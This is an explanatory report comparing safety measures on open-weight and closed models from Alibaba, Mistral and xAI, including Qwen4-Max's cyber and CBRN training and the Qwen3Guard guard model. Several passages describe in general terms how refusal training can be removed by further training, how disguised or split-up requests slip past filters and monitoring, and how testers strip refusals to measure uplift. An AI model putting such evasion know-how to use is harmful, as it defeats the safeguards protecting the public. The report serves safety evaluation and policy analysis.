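# Safety effort at Alibaba, Mistral and xAI across their open and closed models

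## The model lines, and which safety measures stay with released weights

Alibaba, Mistral AI and xAI develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each company lets anyone download some of its models and keeps others on servers that it or a partner controls. A developer can watch, filter and change a model on its own servers, but it loses most of that control over downloaded copies. The same amount of safety work can therefore protect a downloadable model much less than one that stays on the developer's servers.

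Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company based in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, describes Qwen as the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral AI in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, and it has combined free downloads with paid hosted access. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, the same year. Sina's *xAI开源核心构建工具Grok Build 推动AI开发领域技术共享* (2026) gives xAI's current name as SpaceXAI, though the old name remains common.

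A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence. A closed model runs only on its developer's or a partner's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). A model line is a series of models that one developer releases in the same way, open or closed.

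"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mistral Large 3 is typical. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index shows that the weights can be downloaded but that no information is available about the data for either stage of training. Outsiders can therefore run such a model but cannot check what its developer filtered out of the data.

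### Which models are open

The table gives the main general-purpose releases since 2025, plus xAI's first open one.

| Developer | Model | Date | Status | Licence | Route of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Download |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | Proprietary | Alibaba's API |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | About the start of April 2026 | Closed | Proprietary | Alibaba's API |
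| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Open-weight | Open to download, with conditions for larger model providers | Download; outside hosts |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Closed service built on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Proprietary | Qwen Cloud |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | Proprietary | QwenCloud API; Alibaba's apps |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed | Proprietary | Mistral's API |
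| Mistral | Medium 3.1 | August 2025 | Closed | Proprietary | Mistral's API |
| Mistral | Large 3, Ministral 3 | 2 December 2025 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Download; Mistral's API; outside hosts |
| Mistral | Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Download; Mistral's API |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Open-weight | Modified MIT | Download; Mistral's API |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | Open-weight | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License (a modified MIT licence) | Download; Mistral's API |
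| xAI | Grok-1 | Weights March 2024 | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 | Download |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed, weights promised | Proprietary | X subscription |
| xAI | Grok 2 (Musk's "Grok 2.5") | Weights August 2025 | Open-weight | Grok 2 Community License Agreement | Download |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Closed | Proprietary | xAI's servers |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive software licences, which allow commercial use and modification with few conditions. The modified versions of these licences add restrictions, mostly on who may sell the model as a service.

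A third-party *Qwen3 model card* lists Qwen3 as an April 2025 release under Apache 2.0. Press accounts conflict about Alibaba's largest models, which it calls Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", which suggests that those were open. Seven months earlier, *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) had reported that Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without open weights in September 2025 and had kept every frontier release since then behind its API.

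On Hugging Face, the site where developers usually post model weights, Qwen describes Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". So the Max models were closed until August 2026, when one generation came out with weights, and the next, Qwen4-Max, was closed again in November. Stan's contrast therefore holds only for Qwen4-Max's immediate predecessor, not for earlier Max models. Jordamøn was writing in April, four months before the one open Max release.

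Even in August, the downloadable model and the hosted product differed. Qwen3.8-Max is the hosted version of the same weights, and Qwen says its extras include image input, an option to switch off step-by-step reasoning, a longer default context and built-in tools. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes no safety measures. The hosting company Vercel makes the same distinction between the two versions, and adds that the licence sets conditions for model providers above an earnings threshold.

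Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max through its API and its Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder apps. It has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon". TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that Alibaba gave no names, sizes, licence or date for them.

Mistral has mostly moved in the opposite direction, from closed towards open weights. *Mistral Large*, a summary on DAIR.AI's academy site, describes the first model of that name, from early 2024, as a closed-weight flagship. Its July 2024 successor has a Hugging Face repository (Mistral AI, *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407*). Mistral released Large 3 and the three small Ministral models together under Apache 2.0 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025), and later released Small 4 under the same licence (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026).

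The Medium models became open-weight later. When Medium 3 launched, Willison (2025), in *7th May 2025*, noted Mistral's hint that a larger open model was coming, which is consistent with Medium 3 not being open. In December 2025, Mistral AI's documentation labelled Large 3 "open-weight" but not Medium 3.1. heise's *Mistral AI* reported that Medium 3.5 was released in April 2026 with its weights on Hugging Face.

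Mistral AI released Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and said the weights were "coming soon". It promised to release them by the end of the month, and they appeared on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone may train the model further and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence.

Mistral now has very few closed models left. The company's own general-purpose models in Mistral AI's *Models Overview* are now Large 4, Small 4 and Ministral 3, all of them open-weight, and the page lists Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 among deprecated and retired models. Mistral AI labels OCR 4.1, a document-reading service, "Premier" where it gives other models an open licence. news.at also mentions a specialised variant of Large 4 for selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, but does not explain whether those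 partners receive weights or only access. For Mistral's current flagship, the useful comparison is therefore between the same weights running on Mistral's servers and on somebody else's.

xAI releases weights late. At the launch of Grok 3, Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees* reported a plan to open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was running stably, probably within months. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, accordingly describes a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024". Musk has promised the same for Grok 3. His promise consisted of a one-word "Yes" to a question on X, which LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) covered on 9 February 2026. A news search turned up no report that the weights have appeared since, so the table counts Grok 3 as closed.

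In July 2026 xAI published the source code of Grok Build, a programming assistant that runs on Grok 4.5, but the model itself remains closed. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) lists the published parts as the assistant's main loop, tools, interface and extension system. The article presents the release as freeing users from xAI's cloud, though none of the parts it lists is a model.

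"Open" therefore means different things at the three companies. At Alibaba it usually means the smaller models, with the flagship as a single exception. At Mistral it now means the flagship, and at xAI it means a model the company has already replaced. If one company's open models received less safety work, the reason could simply be their size or age.

### What a download keeps

Safety effort here means work meant to prevent harm from a model. A developer can do that work in several places, and whether it comes with the downloaded weights depends on where it was done.

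| Measure | Where it sits | Does it stay with a download? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Yes | Partly, by supplying the missing material |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | In the weights, as behaviour | Yes | Yes, by further training |
| Filters on prompts and answers | On the server | No | There is nothing to undo |
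| Standing instructions that the server adds to each conversation | On the server | No | There is nothing to undo |
| Account monitoring, limits and bans | In the provider's records | No | There is nothing to undo |
| Later fixes | In a newer version | Only if the user fetches that version | Yes, by keeping the old copy |
| A separately released guard model | In its own weights | Only if the user installs it | Yes, by switching it off |

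The first two rows make up safety training, which consists of filtering the training data and later training the model to be less able or less willing to help with harm. Filtering leaves gaps in what the model knows. If a developer removes detailed texts on making a pathogen, for example, a user has to find those texts and either train the model on them or paste them into the prompt. Filtering therefore works best when the material is hard to get.

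In refusal training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. The model still retains the knowledge needed to answer them. A user who has the weights can undo the refusals by running the same procedure on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This takes far less computation than the original training because it only has to change the model's tendency to refuse.

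Many people retrain these models, nearly always for ordinary purposes. Jordamøn counts 113,000 community variations built on Qwen weights. Mistral also offers to adapt its models to customers' needs as a paid service. When it runs the training itself, it can look at the data, which it can't do when someone retrains downloaded weights on their own.

A model's size limits who can run or retrain it. A Ministral model can run on a laptop. The Grok 2 files take up about 500 gigabytes, and xAI's instructions call for eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each, and retraining a model takes more memory than running it. A hobbyist will not remove the refusals from a model that large at home. But a company or a state agency could rent the machines, and a single modified copy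 can then circulate as freely as the original.

A serving-time filter runs on the server with the model to check prompts or answers, and is not part of the model's weights. The filter is often a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some developers also publish guard models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard. A company that downloads an open-weight model can install one alongside it but doesn't have to. Many people use open-weight models through an outside host such as Amazon Bedrock, where the host decides which filters run.

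Account monitoring catches misuse that isn't visible in any single message, such as a user asking for a dangerous procedure in twenty harmless-looking pieces. It requires logs and an identifiable account, and the developer has neither when the model runs on someone else's machine.

A developer's later fixes don't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that defeats a model's refusals. The developer can retrain the hosted version and switch every user to it on the same day, or withdraw the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists that model as deprecated from 31 October 2026, with Large 4 as the replacement. Downloaded copies of Large 3 still run, with whatever flaws they had in December 2025.

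### The same training behind two filters and behind none

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model's refusal training fails on 10% of harmful requests. The developer serves the model behind a prompt filter and an answer filter, each of which misses 20% of the harmful material that reaches it. The developer also releases the same weights for download.

Now send 10,000 harmful requests to each version. On the served model 1,000 get past the training. The first filter misses 200 of those and the second misses 40 of the 200:

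$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.004$$

The served model fails on 0.4% of harmful requests, while the downloaded model fails on 10% if its user adds no filter. Both received identical training, so the same training effort left the downloaded model less protected. If the downloader also trains the refusals away, that model's failure rate might rise to 90%, while the served model's stays at 0.4%.

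Repeated attempts widen the gap. If someone words a request ten different ways and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success on the downloaded model is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. On the served model it is $1 - 0.996^{10}$, or about 4%, and account monitoring may stop the attempts before the tenth.

The example also suggests that a developer should set different priorities for its next month of work on downloaded and served models. If better training halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, it prevents 500 failures in 10,000 on the downloaded model but only 20 on the served one. A third filter as good as the other two would prevent 32 failures on the served model and none on the downloaded one. So a developer that wanted equal protection would have to put more safety training into its open models than into its closed ones.

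Multiplying the three rates assumes that the failures are independent, which probably makes the served model look safer than it is. Requests that get past refusal training are often disguised in code, a rare language or a piece of fiction. The same disguise may fool a filter, particularly if the developer trained the filter on similar examples. Suppose the first filter misses half of the requests that get past the training, and the second misses 80% of what is left. Then 400 of the 10,000 get through, a rate of 4%, even though each filter could still miss only 20% of harmful requests overall. In the worst case, both filters miss every request that gets past the training, and all 1,000 get through, as they would with no filters.

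The served model's advantage could therefore be anywhere from none to very large. Measuring it requires testing the whole system, since it can't be worked out from published miss rates for single components.

### Comparing effort without budgets

We found no budget or headcount figures split by model line for any of the three companies, so we can't compare their safety effort directly. Instead, we rely on public evidence of the work: descriptions of safety training, guard models and filters, documents, and test results.

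A model card is a developer's document on one named model, and a long one that focuses on safety is often called a system card. A safety framework is a company's written rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. One test in such frameworks is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model could give someone real help to cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks.

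The most useful item is a model-specific safety result, meaning a published finding about one named model. One example is Mistral's claim that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyberattack requests, which news.at reports while cautioning that the figure is Mistral's own. A company's general assurance that it tests its models does not qualify, because nobody can check it.

The visible products of safety work are an imperfect measure of effort. They favour companies that like to publish, and a firm might do careful work but keep it quiet for commercial or security reasons. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for example, scores Mistral zero on naming the main public datasets behind its model because Mistral does not disclose them. The score measures disclosure, so it does not imply that Mistral trained its model on no public data. Likewise, failing to find a safety report does not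 establish whether anyone did the safety work.

Alibaba announced new safety measures with Qwen4-Max, but TecAdmin noted that no model card or technical report had come with it, so outsiders have little they can examine to check the claim. The announcement still has some value, because a company that names a specific measure can later be questioned about it.

A fair way to compare open and closed models is to pair one of each from the same developer and about the same date. Each pair can then be compared on the training the developer describes, the filters around the model, the available documents, the laws that apply and the findings of outside testers. Using the same developer removes differences in company culture and home country, and the dates should be close because safety practice across the industry changes from year to year.

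The three companies differ widely in how closely their open and closed models can be matched for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Qwen3.8-Max are the closest pair, because the hosted model builds on the downloadable weights. Mistral's best pair is Medium 3.1 and Large 3, which are four months apart and differ in size. For Large 4, the hosted and downloaded copies can be compared in place of a pair. xAI has no good pair. It was already serving Grok 4 when it released the Grok 2 weights, so any difference between the two could come from a year of development as well as from the manner of release.

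Comparing an open model with a closed one doesn't control for capability, even when the two are closely matched. Developers have more reason to test a stronger model, and Alibaba's strongest model has usually been closed. Events between releases can also affect the comparison, even over a few months. Alibaba added protections for Qwen4-Max after what Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, calls a series of alarming incidents, which had raised concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models. The extra safety work on Qwen4-Max, compared with the open Qwen3.8 released in August, might be due to the closed release, the higher capability or the incidents in between. The smaller open Qwen4 models, if they appear soon, would make a better comparison with Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba will have released them after the same incidents.

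## Safety training in Alibaba's open and closed models

Alibaba described specific safety training when it launched the closed Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Its announcement of Qwen3.8-Max, fifteen weeks earlier, had no passage on safety, although the company was about to publish that model's weights. The difference could reflect a policy of saving new safety work for closed models, or a change in late 2026. The evidence so far fits a change somewhat better, because Qwen3.8-Max was also a hosted flagship and still launched without a safety account. The first open Qwen4 model, which Alibaba released on 4 December, can help test which explanation is right.

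### Qwen3 and Qwen3-Max

Alibaba released the open Qwen3 models in April 2025 and the closed Qwen3-Max five months later. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* describes the closed model as a scaled-up Qwen3, with the same architecture, more than a trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The launch post, titled "Just Scale it" (Qwen, 2025), lists three references: the technical report on the Qwen3 family, a paper on balancing the load between parts of a model, and one on fine-tuning with long texts. Any account of how Alibaba trained the closed model therefore has to start from the report on the open family. If Alibaba used the same recipe for both, any safety training in it also applied to Qwen3-Max.

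The Decoder's article on Qwen3-Max covers training efficiency, hardware failures and test scores, but mentions no extra safety step. One of the tested qualities is "human preference alignment". Tests of this kind mostly measure which answers people like better, so a model can score well on them and still be bad at refusing dangerous requests.

Alibaba sometimes disclosed just as little about its open models. According to *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*, it had not yet published details of their pretraining or reinforcement learning when it updated them in July 2025. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt is used to adjust its weights. The article gives more detail on Qwen3-Coder, an open programming model that Alibaba pretrained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 percent of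 them code. Those figures don't show how much of the code was for carrying out attacks, or whether Alibaba removed any such code.

The safety work that Alibaba did publish that autumn consisted of downloadable models. BestHub's *Inside Qwen's Midnight Release* reports that Alibaba announced Qwen3Guard, its guard model, on the same night as Qwen3-Max. Alibaba also released Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with extra safety training. So nothing in the 2025 pair suggests that Alibaba put more safety work into the closed model.

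### Qwen3.8-Max, first served and then released

Qwen3.8-Max is the most informative case because Alibaba served the model itself before publishing its weights. Alibaba (2026) announced the model on 3 August, opened it to developers through the API and scheduled the weights for the following week. The announcement covers leaderboard positions, architecture, coding and image understanding. It reports no refusal rate, no test of weapons or hacking knowledge, and no step to harden the weights before their release.

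Some of the model's reported abilities would make such tests worthwhile. In an internal trial, it worked on a software project for 16 days without human intervention, writing code, testing it and reading the logs to decide what to do next. A model that can work on a project for that long might also be able to persist in trying to break into a computer system. Alibaba may well have tested for this without publishing the results. A search found no safety result published with the weights. Alibaba later published one, a score for secure code, in November, when it needed a baseline for Qwen4-Max.

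The week between launch and availability for download doesn't look like a safety delay. Alibaba set the date in advance and gave no reason for the gap. A company waiting for test results would normally leave the date open until it had them.

Leaving image input out of the download prevents people from getting around the model's refusals by hiding a harmful request in a picture. But safety probably wasn't Alibaba's reason for leaving it out, since *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the company released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B with its full capabilities under Apache 2.0.

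The licence for the large model also suggests commercial motives. It requires attribution above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies that sell the model as a service, or build coding assistants on it, must seek a separate licence once that business takes in more than $50 million a year. These conditions depend on the size of the business, so they wouldn't apply to a small firm with a dangerous product.

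The downloadable model had the same weights as the hosted one, and therefore the same refusal training, but it lacked Alibaba's server-side checks. Alibaba did not announce any extra training to compensate.

The hosted and open versions have differed since September, when Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, an update of the hosted model with further training for coding and office-style work, according to TechNode. The update's stated purpose was unrelated to safety, but any further training can change how often a model refuses. Comparing today's hosted model with the August weights would therefore include the effect of the update. To avoid this, a tester would need to use the August versions of both.

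### What Alibaba changed for Qwen4-Max

Alibaba described three changes when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November: it filtered cybersecurity data, added security checks to training on software tasks, and trained the model against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three would remain in a downloaded copy, so it is a little odd that Alibaba introduced them in a model that can't be downloaded.

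#### Filtering the cybersecurity data

Alibaba sorted this data by the purpose of the task. It kept material for confirming, detecting and repairing vulnerabilities and removed material meant to build attacking ability, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里巴巴發布新一代AI模型Qwen4-Max 成本降58%並強化安全防護*, a Taiwanese report that cites the Qwen team's WeChat account.

Suppose a website's login form passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, so a visitor can type in a command. The filter keeps defensive tasks, such as finding and rewriting the faulty line, but drops offensive ones, such as using the flaw to copy the customer records and then deleting the traces.

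However, the usual way to confirm that a flaw is real is to trigger it, which is also the first step of an attack. A model trained on the data that Alibaba kept therefore still learns that step. Filtering by purpose can keep a model from practising later steps, such as spreading through a network or avoiding detection, but it can't make a model that is good at finding flaws useless to an attacker.

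Press reports disagree about how much data Alibaba removed. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports that the company removed everything that could be used in an attack, which can't be right if it kept material for confirming vulnerabilities. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, relying on the South China Morning Post, reports that Alibaba filtered only parts of the data.

The filter's effect also depends on which stage of training it covered. Alibaba's wording refers to tasks, which suggests that it filtered the exercises used in later training. If it did not also filter the web pages used in pretraining, the model was still trained on any hacking guides they contained. A technical report could clarify this, but TecAdmin noted that Alibaba had not published one.

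#### Checking code for security as well as function

The second change is meant to stop the model from writing unsafe code for people with no bad intentions, such as a shop owner who asks for a payment page.

In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model writes a program, automatic tests run it, and the model earns a reward if the program works. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a reward system of this kind for the previous generation. The system ran the code, judged text and images against rubrics, and had AI agents inspect the results. Unless a rubric or inspection covered security, a program with a security vulnerability could earn the full reward, and the model would learn to disregard such flaws.

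Singh (2026) reports in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that Alibaba used security checks alongside functional tests for Qwen4-Max. The checks target three types of flaw: code injection, in which a program treats a user's input as a command; memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it; and broken access control, which lets users do things they have no permission to do.

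Alibaba did publish a result for this step, from a test that Clubic calls Last Secure Code Bench. The share of functions that both worked and were secure rose from 22.0% for Qwen3.8-Max to 31.8% for Qwen4-Max. The prompts gave no security hints, which is realistic because most people who ask for a program don't think to ask for a secure one. Clubic rightly calls the increase considerable (45% in relative terms), but Qwen4-Max still fails on more than two thirds of the functions.

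Another weakness of the score is that it counts only functions that both work and are secure, so it can rise just because more functions work. Suppose 44% of the old model's functions worked and half of those were secure, giving a score of 22%. If 64% of the new model's functions work and half of those are secure, it scores 32%, even though its working functions are no more likely to be secure. To rule this out, Alibaba would have to publish the share of functions that worked, whether or not they were secure.

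On the three coding tests in TecAdmin's table (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and ProgramBench), Qwen4-Max beat its predecessor by 9% to 25% in relative terms. Those gains are smaller than the 45% improvement in secure code, so some of that improvement probably came from the security checks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the same percentage gain can be much harder to achieve on one test than on another.

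#### Training against weapons risks

Singh reports dedicated safety datasets and improvements in post-training (all training after pretraining) for the CBRN risks. This sounds like refusal training. None of the accounts mentions removing chemistry or biology texts from the training data, so the model probably still has most of the relevant knowledge.

This training may be enough for a hosted model. Customers can't retrain Qwen4-Max even on Alibaba's own servers, because Alibaba offers no fine-tuning for it in any region, according to TecAdmin. Users of an open model could undo the same training. Filtering would hold up better, but as far as the accounts show, Alibaba filtered only for cyberattacks.

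### The finding that Qwen4-Max adds no significant risk

In Alibaba's own tests, its experts found that the model had become substantially better at cyber defence and safer against offensive use, according to a company statement quoted by ABC Color. 聯合新聞網 adds that they had not found any ability to cause large-scale cyber risk. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks in general.

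Researchers call such an increase "uplift". One way to measure it is to give two groups of people the same difficult task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. A cheaper way is to ask the model questions and have experts judge whether the answers would help someone who already has a search engine. It's unclear from the launch coverage which method Alibaba used, how many experts took part or how large an effect would have counted as significant.

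The results also depend on whether the testers removed the model's refusals. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will show no uplift, whatever it could do without the refusals. That result is useful for a hosted model, whose refusals stay in place unless someone finds a way around them, but it would mean very little for an open one. Testers of an open model have to train the refusals away before they measure uplift.

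Clubic reports that Alibaba's experts judged the model unable to help an ill-intentioned user with chemical or biological weapons, which is a stronger claim than in the other accounts. Finding no evidence of significant help is a much weaker result, and its value depends on how thoroughly the testers looked.

Alibaba's own demonstrations show why it should have looked hard for chemical weapons risks. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, Singh writes, the model made 454 calls to software tools to design and improve 24 candidate molecules. Mint mentions a 48-hour session in which the model searched for a new coolant for computer chips. Someone might use the same process of proposing a molecule, computing its properties and trying again to look for a more toxic compound. These demonstrations don't refute Alibaba's finding, because making a weapon also takes ingredients, a laboratory and practical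 skill. Still, a quiz on textbook chemistry would not test most of what the model can now do.

Alibaba ran the safety evaluations itself, and nobody outside the company had verified them at launch, according to La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad*. Self-testing is common, and a developer knows its model best. But Alibaba had a commercial interest in a good result, and without a published method, other people can't repeat the tests.

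### A general policy that depends on accounts

Alibaba also has a general policy, *Model Governance*, for all its Qwen products. It sets out six principles, including "Safety and Reliability", and divides safety work into phases for algorithm design, training, safety evaluation and content generation. It prohibits uses such as sexual content involving minors, fraud, promotion of terrorism and surveillance without consent.

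The specific prohibitions in Alibaba's published policy for users don't name chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest are general bans on bypassing security safeguards and on interfering with power grids and other critical systems. So Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max against dangers that the policy barely mentions. The policy might be older than the training, or Alibaba might have written it with everyday misuse in mind.

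Most of Alibaba's enforcement measures work only on its own services. The company relies on automated checks, human review and user reports, and it can issue warnings, remove content, limit accounts or end access. If someone misuses a downloaded model, Alibaba can only take legal action, and only if it learns of the misuse. The policy holds the people and organisations that deploy Qwen responsible, which for an open model means whoever downloaded it.

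The sanctions are also aimed at users who break the rules. The passage on enforcement does not cover what Alibaba would do if one of its own models failed a safety test, such as delaying the release or withholding the weights. A safety framework would have to cover this, above all for open models.

### Reserved for closed flagships, or new for everyone?

The open Qwen4 models should lack the new safety training if Alibaba reserves it for closed flagships, but they should have it too if the company changed its practice in late 2026.

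Alibaba released the open model Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December for local use, coding and long texts (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that the licence is Apache 2.0 and that a compressed version can run on a single graphics card. The article covers the model's performance and uses but mentions no safety work.

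The table compares the launches using only Alibaba's announcements and press coverage at the time, so "Not mentioned" doesn't mean that Alibaba skipped the step.

| Model | Status | Cyber data filtered | Security checks in code training | CBRN training | Safety result at launch | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Closed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The Decoder |
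| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Served, then released | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None | Alibaba |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure-code score; internal findings on misuse | Singh, Clubic, 聯合新聞網 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | Open-weight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | IT之家 |

The last two rows support the first reading, since the closed model has the new steps and the open one doesn't appear to, based on the coverage. But short news items about a small model are unlikely to describe its safety training. Leading Chinese developers published safety test results for only 3.6% of their models, by SemiAnalysis's count, so a lack of published safety information is normal.

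The upper rows count against it. Qwen3-Max was a closed flagship, and its launch coverage mentions none of these steps. Alibaba also didn't cite safety when it closed its best models earlier in 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* attributes that shift to a wish for revenue and notes that it followed changes in the Qwen team's leadership. Secure code isn't exclusive to Alibaba's closed models either, since LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench* lists a score of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an earlier open model. That test may be related to the one Clubic names, but the scores are too far apart to compare without knowing the settings.

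Circumstances changed between August and November. Clubic reports that in late October a locally run version of Alibaba's AI had tried to send data to Beijing, and it sees the new safety work partly as an attempt to repair the company's image. Kiến Thức reports that competitors also acted, with Tencent limiting the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defence and Moonshot deliberately reducing the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These events favour the second reading. If the trouble began with a local copy, it would be strange to fix only a hosted model, although a company mainly worried about its image might do so.

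Each reading could also be right about a different step. Once Alibaba has filtered its cybersecurity data, it can reuse the filtered set for every Qwen4 model with little extra work, and it would have to deliberately put the offensive material back. Training against CBRN risks takes more work because Alibaba has to run and check it for each model. The small open models may well share the filtered data but get less of the other safety training. Alibaba previewed the shared architecture in the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as Willison noted, but models with the same architecture can have very different training data.

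The difference in size also complicates the comparison, since Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion. If Alibaba did less safety work on the smaller model, it may simply have judged that model less dangerous.

### What the open Qwen4 models would have to show

The simplest evidence would be a statement in a model card or technical report that Alibaba used the same filtered data and security checks, including the stage of training at which it applied them. That would support the second reading, though outsiders would still have to take the company's word for it.

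Better evidence would come from testing Qwen4-35B-A3B against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model of the same size from earlier in 2026. Alibaba, or anyone else, could run both through the secure-code test without hints and measure what share of the working functions were secure. If that share rose from one generation to the next, the security checks probably reached the open model too, but if only the share of working functions rose, they probably didn't. Comparing Qwen4-35B-A3B directly with Qwen4-Max wouldn't help much, since the smaller model will write worse code anyway.

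Outsiders have the weights, so they can also test for the data filter. They could give both models the same small amount of training on offensive tasks, under controlled conditions, and measure how quickly each learns. A model that had never practised attacks should score lower at first and need more examples. If the new model learned as fast as the old one, either Alibaba didn't filter its data or the filter made little difference.

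To test CBRN risks, the testers would first train away the refusals and then ask both models expert-level questions. If the open model refused more often before that retraining, this would show that Alibaba had worked on its safety. If it also gave weaker answers afterwards, this would show that Alibaba had removed knowledge from it, which would go beyond anything the company has described for Qwen4-Max.

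Nobody outside Alibaba can run these retraining tests on Qwen4-Max, its closed flagship. Tests on the small open models may therefore be the best independent check on Alibaba's claims about Qwen4-Max, if it trained those models the same way.

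## Alibaba's guard model and its paid guardrail service

Alibaba has documented its guard model in far more detail than the safety training of any main Qwen model. The company released Qwen3Guard for free download in September 2025 and published a technical report on it in October. It also sells its cloud customers a guardrail service built on the same technology. The guard can therefore protect both Alibaba's open and closed models, though people who download a model have to install the guard themselves.

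### How Alibaba labelled the training data

Qwen3Guard checks for nine kinds of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's instructions). Weapon-making comes under violence and hacking under non-violent crime. Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, the two dangers that Alibaba later trained Qwen4-Max against, have no categories of their own.

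Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues trained the guard on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% answers (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). About 27% were in Chinese and 22% in English. For the prompts, the team wrote a few examples of each harm and had language models produce more, often around a given keyword such as "TNT". It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to react to the word "make".

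Harmful answers were harder to get because models with refusal training rarely write them, so the team used models without that training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. It also collected step-by-step reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, since a model's reasoning can contain dangerous material that its final answer leaves out.

Several Qwen models then labelled the samples and voted on each one. The team compared the votes with a small set of human labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that get flagged):

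$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The vote scored above 0.9 out of 1, which is good agreement. But Qwen models supplied most of the labels, so the guard probably makes some of the same mistakes they do. If they all mislabel a certain kind of text, voting won't correct the error.

### A class between safe and unsafe

Most guard models classify text as either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the setting. For example, a question about how lock picks work might be fine on a hobby forum but inappropriate in a children's app.

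People rarely label anything "controversial" consistently, so the team found these cases by making models disagree:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half it trained two guards, one with extra safe samples and one with extra unsafe samples. The different mixes made one guard strict and the other loose.
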